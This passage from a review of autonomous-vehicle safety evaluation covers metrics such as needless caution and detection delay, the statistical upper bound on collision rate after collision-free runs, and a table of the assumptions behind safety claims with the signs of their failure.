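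- **Needless caution**, as the share of stops and detours that turn out to have been unnecessary. For replayed road users, the builder can check whether the abandoned path would have stayed clear of the recorded movement. For reactive ones, the simulation has to run again with that path.
- **Coverage**, for each type of scene and each forecast time, together with the size of the region, since a large enough region covers everything.
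- **Detection delay**, from the first action that departs from the model until the forecast includes the new movement, along with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Binny and Dixit average travel times only over successful runs. This is a common choice, but it can make a vehicle that often gets stuck look fast, so the number of unfinished runs should be reported with the average.

### What 20 runs without a collision prove

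If the true collision rate is p, the probability of 20 independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)^20. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

Zero collisions in 20 runs give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the probability of a collision per run. Hu's formula gives the same result with N = 20, k = 0 and c = 0.05. A vehicle with a 5% chance of colliding in each run would still complete all 20 without a collision 36% of the time.

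| Runs without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For a large number of runs with no collisions, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A single collision raises the number of runs needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473. The runs must also be independent and resemble the encounters the claim covers. Testing twenty slight variations of one left turn provides little evidence about other left turns and none about roundabouts.

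### Assumptions behind a safety claim

If a test's assumptions are wrong, running it more times won't correct the error. A reviewer should ask for a written list of the assumptions and for the logs needed to detect when any of them fails.

| Assumption | How a breach would show |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect every relevant road user and measure positions accurately | People first appear at close range, or forecast errors rise for everyone at once |
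| The vehicle responds as its dynamics model predicts | V falls while the monitor is in control, or the vehicle leaves its tracking error bound |
| Road users stay within the allowed actions | Measured braking, acceleration or turning lies outside the set |
| The vehicle can treat road users one at a time | Failures rise with the number of people nearby, or no control satisfies every constraint |
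| The thresholds suit the traffic | A small change in a threshold or time step greatly changes collisions or overrides |
| New encounters are comparable with the calibration data | Coverage falls in a new city, after a software update or when the vehicle drives more assertively |

The sensing assumption is the hardest to check from the vehicle's own data. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a collision check may fail when the system misses a road user entirely. Chang and Ahmed reduce this problem by measuring the actual gap to every road user in the recording, including those their predictor ignored. But a road user missing from the recording produces no forecast error, so calibration cannot account for them. Finding such cases requires a second source of data, such as drone footage or roadside cameras.
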